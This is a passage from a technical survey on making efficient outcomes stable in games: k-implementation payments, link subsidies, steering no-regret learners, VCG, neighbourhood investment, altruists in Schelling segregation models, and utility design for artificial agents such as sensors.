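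*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies how much it costs to bring about a particular outcome with payments alone. The payer promises payments that depend on what everyone does, and the agents must trust it to keep its word. It can't change the rules, forbid any choice or charge the agents. The paper assumes only that agents avoid dominated choices, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

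For an outcome $z$, let $z_{-i}$ stand for the choices of everyone except agent $i$. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the cheapest way to bring about $z$ costs

$$k(z)=\sum_i \max_{x_i}\big[u_i(x_i,z_{-i})-u_i(z)\big],$$

which is the sum of the agents' deviation gains at $z$. It can't cost less, because an agent whose payment falls short of its deviation gain would leave. To show that this amount is enough, the payer promises each agent that its part of $z$ will be at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others choose, and slightly better in some case that won't arise. All agents then choose their parts of $z$, and the payer owes only the deviation gains there.

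If $z$ is an equilibrium, the cost is zero. For example, suppose two agents choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone gets 6 from the fast one or 4 from the slow one, and agents who choose the same provider get half as much each. The payer promises 10 to the first agent if both choose the fast provider, and 10 to the second if both choose the slow one. The first agent then does better with the fast provider whatever the second does, and the second does better with the slow one whatever the first does, so they choose different providers and the payer owes nothing.

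To apply the theorem to a jump game, one can let all agents choose nodes at the same time and give 0 to any who choose the same node. Nobody then gains by choosing an occupied node, so the deviation gains are the same as before.

### What the earlier games would cost

The table applies the formula to games from the earlier sections. The payments are new calculations. The welfare gain is the welfare of the target assignment minus that of the best equilibrium, and the ratio is the payments divided by the welfare gain.

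| Game and target assignment | Ratio | Agents paid | Total payment | Welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents who want unlike neighbours | 1.05 | 1 | 1/12 | 3/12 |
| Four types, 100 reds | 1.47 | 1 | 1 | 97 |
| Two free agents among stubborn ones, $\varepsilon=1/10$ | 10.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Ten agents on a tree, assignment worth 34/4 | 1.03 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| The same tree, optimal assignment | 1.05 | 1 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
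| Core and suburbs, 9,240 agents | 1.66 | 210 | 192 | 3,434 |
| Two millers, 31 bakers | 1.43 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Ten millers, 191 bakers | 1.81 | 9 | 364.5 | 90 |

In the game with stubborn agents, the payment is $\varepsilon/2$ and the gain is $1-\varepsilon/2$, so the payment shrinks as the gap grows. The same happens when $k$ players share a link that costs slightly more than 1. Only player $k$ wants to leave, and a payment of $\varepsilon/k$ is enough to keep it on the link, while the price of stability grows like $H_k$.

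The size of the gap therefore does not predict the payment, because the payment depends on what each agent could gain by leaving on its own, while the gap depends on how much the others lose and where the agents stop moving.

On the tree, Elkind and colleagues compare the best equilibrium with an assignment that costs twice as much to hold as it adds to welfare. The optimal assignment gives higher welfare and costs less to hold. A payment larger than the welfare gain isn't wasteful in itself, since the agent receives what the payer gives up, but a payer who cares about its budget would not make it.

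Keeping the ten millers in place is expensive because the formula counts every miller who would gain by moving. Any of the nine at side locations could move alone to the hub, which has 101 bakers and one miller, and get 50.5 instead of 10. Each must therefore receive 40.5, even though they couldn't all get 50.5 there. These payments total 364.5, more than the assignment's total welfare of 201.

Holding only some of the millers at side locations is much cheaper:

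| Millers held at side locations | Total payment | Welfare gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 20 |
| 4 | 17.7 | 40 |
| 6 | 61.2 | 60 |
| 9 | 364.5 | 90 |

Each miller who stays away from the hub makes it less crowded and therefore more attractive to the others. The welfare gain minus the payments is largest when the payer pays four millers to stay away and leaves five side locations without a miller.

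### Exactly 1, or slightly more

In the four-type game of Narayanan and colleagues, the blue agent gets 1 at $q$ and 2 at $r$. A bonus of 1 at $q$ makes the two places equally good for the blue agent, so the target assignment, with the blue agent at $q$, becomes stable. The old equilibrium, with the blue agent at $r$, also remains stable, because it would gain nothing by moving to $q$. With a bonus of 1.01 it moves, and welfare rises from 208 to 305.

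The green and yellow agents must also be eligible for the bonus. Otherwise the blue agent could be at $s$ with a utility of 3 and the green agent at $r$ with a utility of 2. Neither would move, because the blue agent would get only 2.01 by moving and the green agent would get only 1 at $q$.

Some poor equilibria remain even with a bonus for all three. Suppose two of the 100 reds are at $q$ and $t$, the green agent is at $s$, the blue agent, the yellow agent and the other 98 reds are on $p$ nodes, and $r$ is empty. Those 98 reds get 1 each, and total welfare is 110. Nobody gains by moving to $r$, and nobody can collect the bonus because a red agent occupies $q$.

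Monderer and Tennenholtz's promises remove such equilibria because they cover every agent and depend on where all the others are. For example, the reds would be compensated for sitting on their $p$ nodes while others were out of place. If everyone goes to the target, none of this compensation is paid. If the blue agent is also paid slightly more than 1 at the target, the target is the only equilibrium.

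If the promised payment is exactly 1, the old equilibrium is still an equilibrium, because the blue agent is indifferent between $q$ and $r$ when everyone else keeps to it. Monderer and Tennenholtz rule it out by assuming that agents avoid dominated choices, since going to $r$ is now dominated. A payer who doubts that assumption can promise slightly more than 1.

### Subsidies for links

In network design, a planner may find it easier to subsidise a link than to pay individual users. Augustine, Caragiannis and colleagues (2011), in *Enforcing efficient equilibria in network design games via subsidies*, look for the smallest subsidies that make a given network stable when users split the rest of each link's cost equally. Let link $a$ cost $w_a$, with a subsidy $b_a$ and $n_a$ users. Player $i$ stays on its path $T_i$ if, for every alternative path $T_i'$,

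$$\sum_{a\in T_i}\frac{w_a-b_a}{n_a}\;\le\;\sum_{a\in T_i'}\frac{w_a-b_a}{n_a+1-n_a^i},$$

where $n_a^i$ is 1 if the player already uses the link and 0 otherwise. These conditions are linear in the subsidies. There may be exponentially many alternative paths, but a shortest-path calculation finds any that a player would prefer, so linear programming finds the cheapest subsidies quickly.

In a broadcast game, every node except the root holds one player who wants a connection to the root. Augustine and colleagues prove that subsidies worth 37% of the cost of the cheapest network are always enough to make that network stable. Some networks need that much. If the planner must pay for each link in full or not at all, the subsidies may have to reach 61%.

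A ring of 101 links that cost 1 each, with a root and 100 players, shows where the 37% comes from. The planner can connect everyone by leaving out any one link. If that link is next to the root, the players form a single line. The farthest player pays $H_{100}$, or 5.19, and could build the missing link for 1. Subsidies lower this player's cost most on the links at its end of the line, which few others share. Reducing its cost to 1 takes full subsidies for the last 36 links and about half of the next, a total of 36.5 out of the line's cost of 100. On longer lines, the subsidized share approaches $1/e$, or about 37%.

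Direct payments would cost less than subsidizing links, because most of the subsidy for a link with many users goes to players who would have stayed anyway. Only the seven players farthest from the root want to leave, and their gains from leaving add up to 11.4.

The planner could also leave out the link opposite the root. The players then form two lines of 50, and the farthest player in each pays $H_{50}$, or 4.50. Crossing to the other line would cost it $H_{51}$, or 4.52, so it stays. This network also costs 100 and needs no subsidy. Such a network is easy to find on a ring, but Augustine and colleagues prove that deciding whether a broadcast game has a cheapest network that is stable without subsidies is NP-hard. Approximating the price of stability of a broadcast game to within a factor better than 571/570 is also NP-hard.

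### Paying agents who learn

Agents who play the same game many times may adjust their choices by trial and error. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that each agent's average regret approaches zero over time. Regret is how much more the agent would have earned by sticking to the single best choice in every round. A mediator observes the rounds and pays the agents to steer them toward an equilibrium they might not reach on their own.

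Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1. In each round, an agent that plays its part of the target equilibrium receives a small bonus $\alpha$, plus 1 if any other agent has not played its part. Playing its part is then better than any alternative by at least $\alpha$, whatever the others do. If an agent's regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, it can depart from the target in only about $\sqrt{T}/\alpha$ of them. A smaller bonus saves money in rounds where every agent plays its part, but it allows more departures, which trigger the larger payments. The average payment is lowest when $\alpha$ is about $T^{-1/4}$, and it then falls at the same rate as $T$ grows. Apart from constants that depend on the game, the average payment is 0.1 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.01 over 100 million.

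The total still grows without limit, and Zhang and colleagues show that no fixed total budget is enough. In their example, two players can coordinate on a good equilibrium or a bad one. Once the budget is small compared with the regret the players may accumulate, they can stay at the bad equilibrium in almost every round.

Steering is harder in games with several stages if the mediator sees only the moves that the agents make. In that case, no constant limit on the payment per round works for all games. If the limit may grow with $T$, the average payment can still vanish, but at the slower rate of $T^{-1/8}$.

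With private recommendations, the mediator can also steer agents to correlated equilibria. In Aumann's game, it could secure an average total of nearly 20/3 with almost no payment per round. But to hold the players at the optimum of 8, it must pay each an average of at least 1 per round. If a player received less, its regret for not switching would grow in proportion to $T$. Every unstable assignment likewise requires continuing payments, so in the six-agent game of Narayanan and colleagues the payer would owe about 1/12 in every round.

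A payer who counts this money as a cost would not choose the optimum in Aumann's game, because its welfare of 8 minus payments of 2 leaves 6, less than the 20/3 from the best correlated equilibrium without payments. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) studies such a payer, who also doesn't know the agents' utilities at the start. Its solution concept, a correlated equilibrium with payments, combines recommendations and payments. Against agents with vanishing regret, no payer can guarantee a higher long-run value after payments than the best such equilibrium gives.

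### Finding the assignment worth paying for

Once the planner has a target assignment, the payment is easy to calculate, because the planner only has to check what each agent would get at each empty node. Finding the target can be much harder: Kanellopoulos and colleagues prove that finding an optimal assignment is NP-hard even when all agents have the same type and count themselves as part of their neighbourhood. With $s$ agents, welfare can reach its maximum of $s-1$ only if the graph has a clique of $s$ nodes, meaning that they are all adjacent to one another. A fast method for finding the optimal assignment would therefore also find such a clique if one exists, which is a well-known hard problem.

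Elkind and colleagues obtain the same result for agents who don't count themselves, by adding one stubborn blue agent next to every node. A red agent with $r$ red neighbours then gets $r/(r+1)$, as if it counted itself. For agents who trade places, Agarwal and colleagues prove hardness for any number of types greater than two. *Welfare Guarantees in Schelling Segregation* (2020) extends the hardness to regular graphs with an agent on every node. On these graphs the optimal assignment is always stable if agents can only trade places, so a planner may be unable to find it even when no payments are needed to keep agents there.

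The problem is easier on trees, where Elkind and colleagues give a method whose running time is polynomial in the number of agents for any fixed number of types, though the exponent grows with the number of types. They note that their proofs don't rule out fast methods for finding nearly optimal assignments. A planner using such a method would still have to check the deviation gains, because holding agents at an assignment with slightly lower welfare may cost much more, as it does on the tree with ten agents.

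Accepting any of several outcomes doesn't make the payer's problem easier in general. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that it is NP-hard to decide whether a payer can secure an outcome from a given set within a given budget.

### When the planner doesn't know what agents want

The formula for the payment requires the agents' utilities, and agents have a reason to exaggerate what they would gain by leaving. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, deals with this by asking each agent how much it values every assignment. It chooses the assignment $v^*$ with the highest reported total and charges agent $i$

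$$c_i=\max_{v}\sum_{j\ne i}u_j(v)-\sum_{j\ne i}u_j(v^*),$$

where the maximum is over assignments without agent $i$. The charge is the total loss that the agent's presence causes the others. If they benefit from its presence, the charge is negative and the agent receives money. After the charge, the agent is left with $SW(v^*)$ minus a number that its own report can't affect. It therefore wants the mechanism to find the true optimum, and it reports honestly.

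In the game with two millers and 31 bakers, suppose the planner knows the bakers' utilities but not the millers'. VCG puts one miller at each location. If the miller at B were absent, the other miller would take its place, and the remaining agents would have a total of 22. With the miller at B present, those agents have 12, so it pays 10 and is left with 11. The miller at A raises the others' total from 22 to 23 by serving the bakers there, so it receives 1 and also ends up with 11.

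The VCG payments work only if the planner can hold the millers to their assigned places. If the miller at A could keep its payment of 1 after moving to B, it would have 11.5. If it loses the payment by moving, it has only 10.5 at B and stays. So besides honest reports, the planner needs to observe where agents go and enforce the charges. The payer in *K-Implementation* can't charge anyone, whereas classical mechanism design assumes a centre that controls the rules.

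VCG can also be expensive. In the four-type game with 100 reds, the blue agent adds 100 to the utility of the others, and the green and yellow agents add 99 each. The mechanism would pay these three agents a total of 298 and charge the reds nothing. If the planner knew the utilities, a payment of 1 to the blue agent would be enough.

If types are private, VCG no longer guarantees that agents report truthfully, because an agent's type affects its neighbours' utility. Suppose a red and a blue agent are side by side, have nowhere else to go and want neighbours of their own type. If the blue agent claims to be red, the mechanism counts the red agent's utility as 1 instead of 0 and lowers the blue agent's charge by 1. Neither agent's true utility from the assignment changes, so the blue agent gains 1 by lying.

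Monderer and Tennenholtz also consider a payer who does not run the VCG auction and sees only the bids. When the bidders' values are private, the payer can't in general bring about an equilibrium at zero cost. In a restricted class of VCG auctions, which they call frugal, the payer can do so for any equilibrium in which each bidder's strategy remains best whatever the others' values are.

### Where the money comes from

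The agents who benefit from the optimal assignment can often afford the payment. In the four-type game, each of the 100 red agents gains 1 when the blue agent returns to $q$, and a tax of slightly more than 0.01 on each would fund the payment. In the game with stubborn agents, the agent at $z_2$ gains 1, and its neighbour needs a payment of only 0.05. A voluntary collection might still fail, because each red agent would do better to let the other 99 pay.

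*Subsidy design for better social outcomes* (2024) adds the subsidies back into the social cost to account for taxation. Giving agents money therefore counts as an improvement only if it leads them to a better outcome. The paper also proves that finding the optimal total subsidy is NP-hard in the games it studies.

The planner could not pay the ten millers 364.5 out of taxes, because total welfare is only 201. But a planner who can charge agents doesn't need to pay them. If each miller at the hub owes a toll of slightly more than 40.5, a lone miller there keeps about 60. If a second miller joined, each would get 50.5 before the toll and just under 10 after it, so the other nine prefer their side locations. The toll makes the optimal assignment stable and raises about 40.5.

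## Investment in neighbourhoods and the effect of a few altruists

A planner can spend money on neighbourhoods instead of paying people to stay where they are. *Cities at Play* (Gairing, Vetta and Zhao, 2026) studies how such spending changes where people choose to live. Each neighbourhood has a limited capacity, and everyone in it gets the same utility, which depends only on the number of residents. This utility typically rises at first, because shops, schools and buses need enough people, and then falls as the neighbourhood becomes crowded. The population is so large that a single move has no noticeable effect.

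All residents are of one type, but spare capacity can represent a second type. A preference for a half-full neighbourhood then becomes a preference for an even mix. But spare capacity has no utility, so welfare includes only the residents' utility.

### An improvement that empties a neighbourhood

The main example of Gairing and colleagues has two neighbourhoods, here called North and South. Each has room for the whole population, whose size is set to 1, and each is most attractive when half full. The table gives a resident's utility when a neighbourhood is empty, half full and full, and utility is linear between these points.

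| | North | South | Only equilibrium | Welfare | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.05, 1, 0 | 0.05, 1, 0 | half in each | 1 | 1 |
| After South improves | 0.05, 1, 0 | 0.15, 1.1, 0.1 | all in South | 0.1 | 1.05 |
| After North improves too | 0.15, 1.1, 0.1 | 0.15, 1.1, 0.1 | half in each | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The first improvement makes South better by 0.1 at every level of population. With half the people in each neighbourhood, a resident of North gets a utility of 1 and could get 1.1 in South, so people start to leave. Each departure makes North emptier and South more crowded, which lowers utility in both, but utility stays slightly higher in South. When 30% of the people are left in North, they get 0.62, compared with 0.70 in South. The moves end only when everyone lives in South and gets 0.1.

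Gairing and colleagues write $\delta$ for 0.05, so the optimum is worth $1+\delta$ and the equilibrium $2\delta$. They call the ratio between them a price of anarchy. Because the game has only one equilibrium, it is also the price of stability:

$$\frac{1+\delta}{2\delta} = \frac{1.05}{0.1} = 10.5.$$

It grows without limit as $\delta$ shrinks. Even though the improvement to South is then tiny, it destroys almost all welfare. Gairing and colleagues compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey longer.

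An equally small improvement to North makes the two neighbourhoods identical again. People then spread out evenly, and welfare rises from 0.1 to 1.1, which is more than the optimum before North was improved.

### A city and its suburbs

The second example has one million people, an inner city with room for all of them and ten suburbs with room for 100,000 each. If every area is half full, utility is 100 in the city and 101 in the suburbs, so people leave the city until it is 16% full and the suburbs are 84% full. Everyone then has a utility of 49. An investment raises the city's utility by 7 when it is empty, by 1 when it is half full and by nothing when it is full. People return until every area is again half full, and everyone has a utility of 101.

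Gairing and colleagues say that the only equilibrium before the investment is the one with the emptied city, but their proof assumes that all suburbs have the same population. There is another equilibrium in which one suburb is empty, the other nine have about 53,500 residents each and the city has 519,000. Everyone then gets 96.2, and nobody would move to the empty suburb, which offers only 26. The best equilibrium therefore achieves at least 95.7% of the optimum. The flight to the suburbs can still lead to a bad equilibrium, but a good one also exists, unlike in the collapse of North.

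### How much investment is enough

The main theorem of Gairing and colleagues applies to any number of neighbourhoods with concave utilities, meaning that each further resident adds less utility than the one before or takes away more. For any share $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, investments costing at most $0.81\varepsilon^2$ times the optimum can ensure that every equilibrium is worth at least $\varepsilon$ times the optimum.

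The cost of an investment is the area between the old and new utility curves, with population on the horizontal axis. Raising North's utility by 0.1 across its capacity of 1 therefore costs 0.1. Gairing and colleagues argue that a school or a park costs about the same however many people live nearby, so an improvement should cost the same at every level of population. By this measure, the inner-city investment costs 2.2% of the optimum.

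The proof puts a floor under the utility of selected neighbourhoods, so that they remain tolerable when nearly empty or nearly full. Suppose a neighbourhood has capacity $c$ and its utility peaks at $h$. A floor at $\varepsilon h$ changes only the two ends of the curve. Because the curve is concave, the gaps below the floor fit into two triangles of height $\varepsilon h$ whose bases add up to at most $\varepsilon c$. The cost is therefore at most

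$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\, c\, h.$$

Halving the floor halves both the height and the width of the gaps, which is why the cost depends on the square of $\varepsilon$.

The choice of neighbourhoods depends on the products $c\,h$:

- **If one neighbourhood has a product of at least 0.618 times the optimum**, the planner improves only that one and sets the floor at $\varepsilon$ times the optimum divided by $c$. If the neighbourhood is full in an equilibrium, its residents alone supply the required welfare. If it has room, nobody anywhere can be getting less than the floor, because they would move in. The population is at least $c$, so welfare is again high enough.
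- **If there is no such neighbourhood**, the planner ranks them by peak utility and improves them from the top until their products add up to at least the optimum. If all of these are full, their floors supply the required welfare. Otherwise, the highest-ranked one with room guarantees its floor to everyone who lives outside the full ones ranked above it, and this is also enough.

In the second case, the last neighbourhood adds less than 0.618 times the optimum, so the products add up to at most 1.618 times the optimum. Half of that is 0.81 times the optimum. The first case has the same limit, because $1/0.618$ is also 1.618.

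For North and South, a floor of 0.525 under South guarantees half the optimum, at a cost of 0.08. Everyone still moves to South, but they now get 0.525 instead of 0.1. Raising North by 0.1 costs only slightly more and yields 1.1. The method in the proof therefore secures a minimum but isn't designed to find the best investment.

### The price of a stronger guarantee

According to a second theorem, some cities need an investment of at least $0.12\varepsilon^2$ times the optimum. In the example behind it, one neighbourhood gives each of its $x$ residents $1-x$, and the other always gives 0. The optimum is 1/4, with half the people in each neighbourhood, but everyone moves to the first and gets 0. Guaranteeing at least $\varepsilon/4$ to each resident of the first neighbourhood requires an investment of $\varepsilon^2/32$, which is $\varepsilon^2/8$ times the optimum.

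| Guaranteed share of the optimum | Always enough | Needed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 20% | 3% |
| 90% | 66% | 10% |
| 100% | 81% | 12.5% |

The last two columns are also percentages of the optimum. Guaranteeing the first 10% of the optimum requires an investment of at most 0.8% of the optimum, whereas raising the guarantee from 90% to 100% raises the limit on investment by 15 percentage points. Gairing and colleagues illustrate the theorem with $\varepsilon = 1/10$, for which an investment of $100 million guarantees welfare of $1.235 billion. This assumes that one unit of area costs as much as one unit of utility is worth.

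On the same assumption, the gap between the guaranteed share and the maximum cost is largest at $\varepsilon = 0.618$, where it is 31% of the optimum. If the current equilibrium is already worth more than that, the theorem doesn't guarantee that any investment will pay for itself.

The lower bound also needs an assumption that Gairing and colleagues don't state. Suppose the planner raises the first neighbourhood's utility only when it is more than 99% full, so that utility rises from 0.01 at 99% to 0.125 at 100%. Everyone still moves there and gets 0.125, half of the optimum. The area between the curves is 0.0006, compared with 0.0078 for a floor at 0.125, and a narrower peak would make it even smaller. The bound holds if crowding may never raise utility in either neighbourhood. The example also shows a weakness in the measure of cost, which is almost zero here even though the whole population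 receives the benefit.

For the same reason, comparisons with direct payments need care. A payment that depends on where people live can cost less than investment. If everyone in North received 0.1, half the population would live there, and the payments would total 0.05, half the cost of improving North. Gairing and colleagues write that handouts would cost far more than their investments, but they mean cash that makes up for all the missing utility.

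### Residents who give some weight to others

A planner could leave the neighbourhoods as they are if residents took some account of the harm they cause by moving. Grauwin, Bertin and colleagues (2009), in *Competition between collective and individual dynamics*, model a city of many equal blocks in which each agent weighs a move by

$$\Delta u + \alpha\,(\Delta U - \Delta u).$$

Here $\Delta u$ is the mover's gain and $\Delta U$ is the change in social welfare, so the term in brackets is the externality. Its weight $\alpha$ runs from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for one who cares only about welfare. A planner could achieve the same effect with a tax equal to $\alpha$ times the harm to others. Agents usually move when this sum is positive, but their decisions are partly random.

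Utility rises from 0 in an empty block to 1 in a half-full one and then falls to $m$ in a full one. If half of all homes are occupied, everyone can have a utility of 1. Yet selfish agents abandon some blocks and crowd into the others. This happens because when a few people leave a half-full block by chance, the rest have fewer neighbours and more reason to leave, until the block is empty.

Grauwin and colleagues use a potential function, which they call the link, to explain where this process ends. It adds up the utility that each resident would get on arrival if the blocks filled one person at a time. A selfish move changes the link by exactly the mover's gain. When $m=0$, the link per resident is 0.5 in a half-full block and 0.586 in a block that is 71% full, although each resident's utility is 1 in the first and only 0.586 in the second. With a little noise, the city almost always settles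 where the link is highest, so its blocks end up crowded.

For agents who give weight to others, the potential function is a mixture of welfare and the link, with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. The half-full blocks win once $\alpha$ reaches

$$\alpha_c = \frac{1}{3-2m}.$$

This is 1/3 for $m=0$, 1/2 for $m=0.5$ and 0.71 for $m=0.8$. All three values are below $\alpha=1$, the level at which a tax covers the whole externality, which economists would normally expect to be necessary. But if people mind crowding only a little, a small weight may achieve nothing. For $m=0.8$, average utility does not rise until $\alpha$ passes 0.2. The formula is exact for very large blocks and vanishing noise.

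*Dynamical cooperation model for mitigating the segregation phase in Schelling's model* (Okada, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) simulates a weight that varies from block to block. The weight is high in blocks close to half full, whose residents would otherwise refuse to move to emptier ones, and low elsewhere. In a city where a fifth of the homes were occupied, average utility jumped at a mean weight of about 0.1, compared with 0.5 when the weight was the same everywhere. If the weight were imposed as a tax, the people with the best places would pay most of it.

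In these models, the price of stability is 1 whenever the agents can fill some of the blocks exactly halfway, because everyone then gets the maximum. The weight agents place on others therefore helps them reach or keep an equilibrium that already exists. It can also make an unstable optimum stable, as it does after the improvement to South. Each person who leaves an evenly divided North then gains 0.1 and lowers the others' total welfare by 1.95, so a weight of just over 5% is enough to stop the move. Checking every other move shows that the even split is then the only equilibrium.

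### Half a block of altruists

*Giant catalytic effect of altruists in Schelling's segregation model* (Jensen, Matreux and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens if most agents are completely selfish and a few care only about social welfare. It uses the same kind of city with $m=0$ and 40% of the homes occupied. At each step, the simulation picks a random agent and a vacant home in another block. A selfish agent moves if doing so would raise its own utility, and an altruist moves if doing so would raise total utility.

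Selfish agents alone end up in blocks about 71% full, with an average utility of 0.586. With $Q$ blocks and a share $\rho_0$ of homes occupied, the average reaches 1 once the share of altruists is

$$p = \frac{1}{2\rho_0 Q}.$$

The average reaches 1 once there are enough altruists to fill half of one block, however large the city is. In a city of 8,000 residents and 100 blocks with 200 homes each, that takes 100 altruists, or 1.25% of residents. With four times as many blocks and residents, it still takes 100, or 0.31%. Fewer than about 58 altruists have no effect, and between 58 and 100 the average rises steadily from 0.586 to 1.

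The altruists achieve this by repeatedly making room:

1. Selfish agents gather in crowded blocks. Altruists leave these blocks, because their many former neighbours gain more than the altruists lose.
2. The altruists collect in a single sparse block. When it is full enough to offer more than the crowded blocks do, selfish agents start to move in.
3. Once the block is more than half full, the altruists leave again and gather elsewhere. The crowded blocks now have fewer residents, and the cycle repeats until they are only half full.

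Jensen and colleagues call the effect catalytic because the same altruists can go through this cycle repeatedly. Their formula is an approximation that assumes all crowded blocks have the same density and the altruists gather in one block, but it agrees closely with their simulations.

The altruists succeed because half-full blocks are already an equilibrium for selfish agents. When the optimum is unstable, a few altruists help much less. In the example with North and South after the first improvement, selfish people prefer South whatever others do. If 10% of the population were altruists, they would live in North and everyone else in South. Welfare would be 0.29, compared with 0.10 without altruists and 1.05 at the optimum. Half the population would have to be altruists to reach the optimum. Neither paper includes this calculation.

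### Where altruists help less

The blocks in these models have fixed borders, whereas real neighbourhoods overlap. Garnier-Brun, Zakine and Benzaquen (2024), in *Hydrodynamics of Cooperation and Self-Interest in a Two-Population Occupation Model*, gave each agent its own surroundings and found a similar effect. In one simulation, selfish agents formed dense clusters on a half-occupied board, and then 12% of them became altruists. The altruists moved to the edges of the clusters, which then spread out. When there was little noise, dedicated altruists did far more good than the same share of altruistic decisions spread randomly among all agents, because only dedicated altruists can gather where they are useful.

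The result depends more heavily on which moves are allowed. *Intriguing effects of underlying star topology in Schelling's model with blocks* (Su, Xiong and Zhang, 2020) allows moves only between a central block and the blocks around it. When all agents are selfish, average utility reaches almost 1. They leave the sparse outer blocks through the centre, emptying these blocks one at a time, and fill the other outer blocks to about half. Altruists in a sparse outer block can move only to the crowded centre, which would lower total utility, so they stay and keep their blocks from emptying. Average utility falls steadily as the share of altruists rises, to about 0.8 when all agents are altruists.

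Agents may also consider only the people they would live beside. In the simulations in *Extending Schelling's segregation model from self orientation to social orientation* (Yu and Jin, 2025), an agent rejects a home if, for instance, moving there would make a satisfied neighbour dissatisfied. These agents end up less segregated than Schelling's and need fewer moves, and all of them are still satisfied. The simulations count satisfied agents instead of adding up utilities, so they don't measure the kind of welfare gain that Jensen and colleagues found.

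### Evidence from people

Gairing and colleagues prove both of their bounds, the second under the added assumption about crowding, and Grauwin and colleagues' threshold is exact for very large blocks. The findings on altruists come from approximate calculations and simulations. None of these studies tested its results on people, though Gairing and colleagues name experiments as a next step. They mention the Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao, which cost $100 million to build and brings the local economy an estimated $650 million a year, but much of that money comes from tourists, not from residents who changed neighbourhoods.

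Experiments with simpler versions of Schelling's model suggest that people may not move as these agents do. Tsvetkova, Nilsson and colleagues (2015), in *An Experimental Study of Segregation Mechanisms*, had 399 Swedish high-school students move coloured avatars around a shared board. In one game, players scored best with a mix of their own and the other colour around them. Simulated agents became segregated under these rules, because those who could not find an ideal place accepted one on their own colour's side of the border. The students mixed instead. They kept moving whenever their score was below the maximum, often to places that were no better. A half-full block might not last long among such players, because they would also leave places that no selfish agent in the models would give up.

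Moving was free in that experiment. In the laboratory experiments in *Strategic behaviour in Schelling dynamics*, full segregation became less common as the cost of moving rose. Moving is also free in the models of Grauwin, Jensen and their colleagues, where the altruists in particular must move repeatedly. In *The politics of physicists' social models*, Jensen (2019) warns against applying such models to real cities. In his view, they can correct mistaken intuitions, such as the belief that a segregated city must have intolerant residents, but they can't explain why any particular city is segregated.

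## Giving artificial agents utility functions that make the optimum stable

Payments and taxes change the behaviour of agents who already have preferences. A designer who builds artificial agents, such as sensors, robots or driverless vehicles, can also choose their preferences. Welfare is then whatever the designer wants the agents to achieve together, and it need not equal the sum of the utilities they try to maximise.

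### Welfare with and without the agent

One choice of utility makes every optimal assignment stable. Each agent maximises its marginal contribution, which is welfare with the agent present minus welfare if the agent were absent and everyone else stayed in place:

$$U_i(v) = W(v) - W(v_{-i}).$$

Here $W$ is welfare and $v_{-i}$ is the assignment $v$ with agent $i$ removed. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), Wolpert and Tumer call this utility function the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what his town would be like if he had never been born.

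If agent $i$ moves alone and the assignment changes from $v$ to $v'$, the second term stays the same, because it depends only on where the others are. Therefore,

$$U_i(v') - U_i(v) = W(v') - W(v).$$

Welfare rises by exactly what the mover gains, so it is a potential function and the price of stability is 1.

The game with $x$ red agents and one blue, one green and one yellow shows the effect. In this new calculation, welfare is still the sum, over all agents, of the number of other types around each one. Welfare would be $2x+4$ without the blue agent, and it is $3x+5$ with the blue agent at $q$ and $2x+8$ with it at $r$. The blue agent therefore contributes $x+1$ at $q$ and 4 at $r$, so it stays at $q$ whenever $x$ exceeds 3.

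However, bad equilibria can remain. For example, the assignment with a welfare of 110, which was also stable with the bonus at $q$, is stable here because no agent can raise welfare by jumping to the empty node $r$.

The designer could also give every agent total welfare as its utility. This differs from the marginal contribution only by $W(v_{-i})$, which the agent can't affect, so the equilibria are the same and, as *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) notes, so is the price of anarchy. But Wolpert and Tumer consider total welfare a poor choice in practice, because it requires centralised communication and agents learn badly from it. When many agents move at once, each has trouble telling how much of the change in welfare it caused.

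### Two sensors and three regions

For covering problems, the worst-case welfare of the remaining equilibria is known exactly. In these problems, each agent chooses a set of resources from its own list of options, and welfare is the total value of the resources that at least one agent covers. *Balancing Asymptotic and Transient Efficiency Guarantees in Set Covering Games* (Konda, Chandan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of sensors that can each watch certain regions. When $m$ agents cover a resource worth $v_r$, each gets $v_r f(m)$ from it. The designer chooses $f$, with $f(1)=1$. Under marginal contribution, $f(m)=0$ for $m \geq 2$, because a second agent adds nothing to a resource that is already covered.

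*Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games* (Konda, Chandan and colleagues, 2024) shows how two agents can get stuck in a suboptimal assignment. Suppose regions A, B and C are worth 1, 1.1 and 0.1. The first sensor can watch A or B, and the second can watch B or C. Welfare is highest, at 2.1, when they watch A and B. But if the first sensor chooses B, the second would add nothing there, so it chooses C and welfare is 1.2. Neither sensor gains by moving alone, since the first would get 1 instead of 1.1 and the second would get 0 instead of 0.1.

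The sensors leave this assignment if each gets half of a region's value when both watch it. The second sensor then joins the first at B, where it gets 0.55 instead of 0.1. The first sensor's utility drops to 0.55, so it moves to A and gets 1.

### The best rule for the worst equilibrium

Gairing (2010), in *Covering Games*, presents the rule that gives the best guarantee for the worst equilibrium, which he had first published in 2009:

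$$f(m) = \frac{(m-1)!}{e-1}\left(e - \sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{i!}\right).$$

Two agents at the same resource get 0.418 of its value each, three get 0.254 and four get 0.180.

For any rule that never increases with $m$, the price of anarchy is at most $1+\chi$, where $\chi$ is the largest value of $m f(m) - f(m+1)$. The proof is short if each agent covers one resource and the optimal assignment sends every agent to a different one. In an equilibrium, an agent gets at least what it would get by moving to its optimal resource. If nobody covers that resource, this is the resource's full value. If $m$ agents already cover it, this is at least $f(m+1)$ times its value. Adding these inequalities over all agents gives

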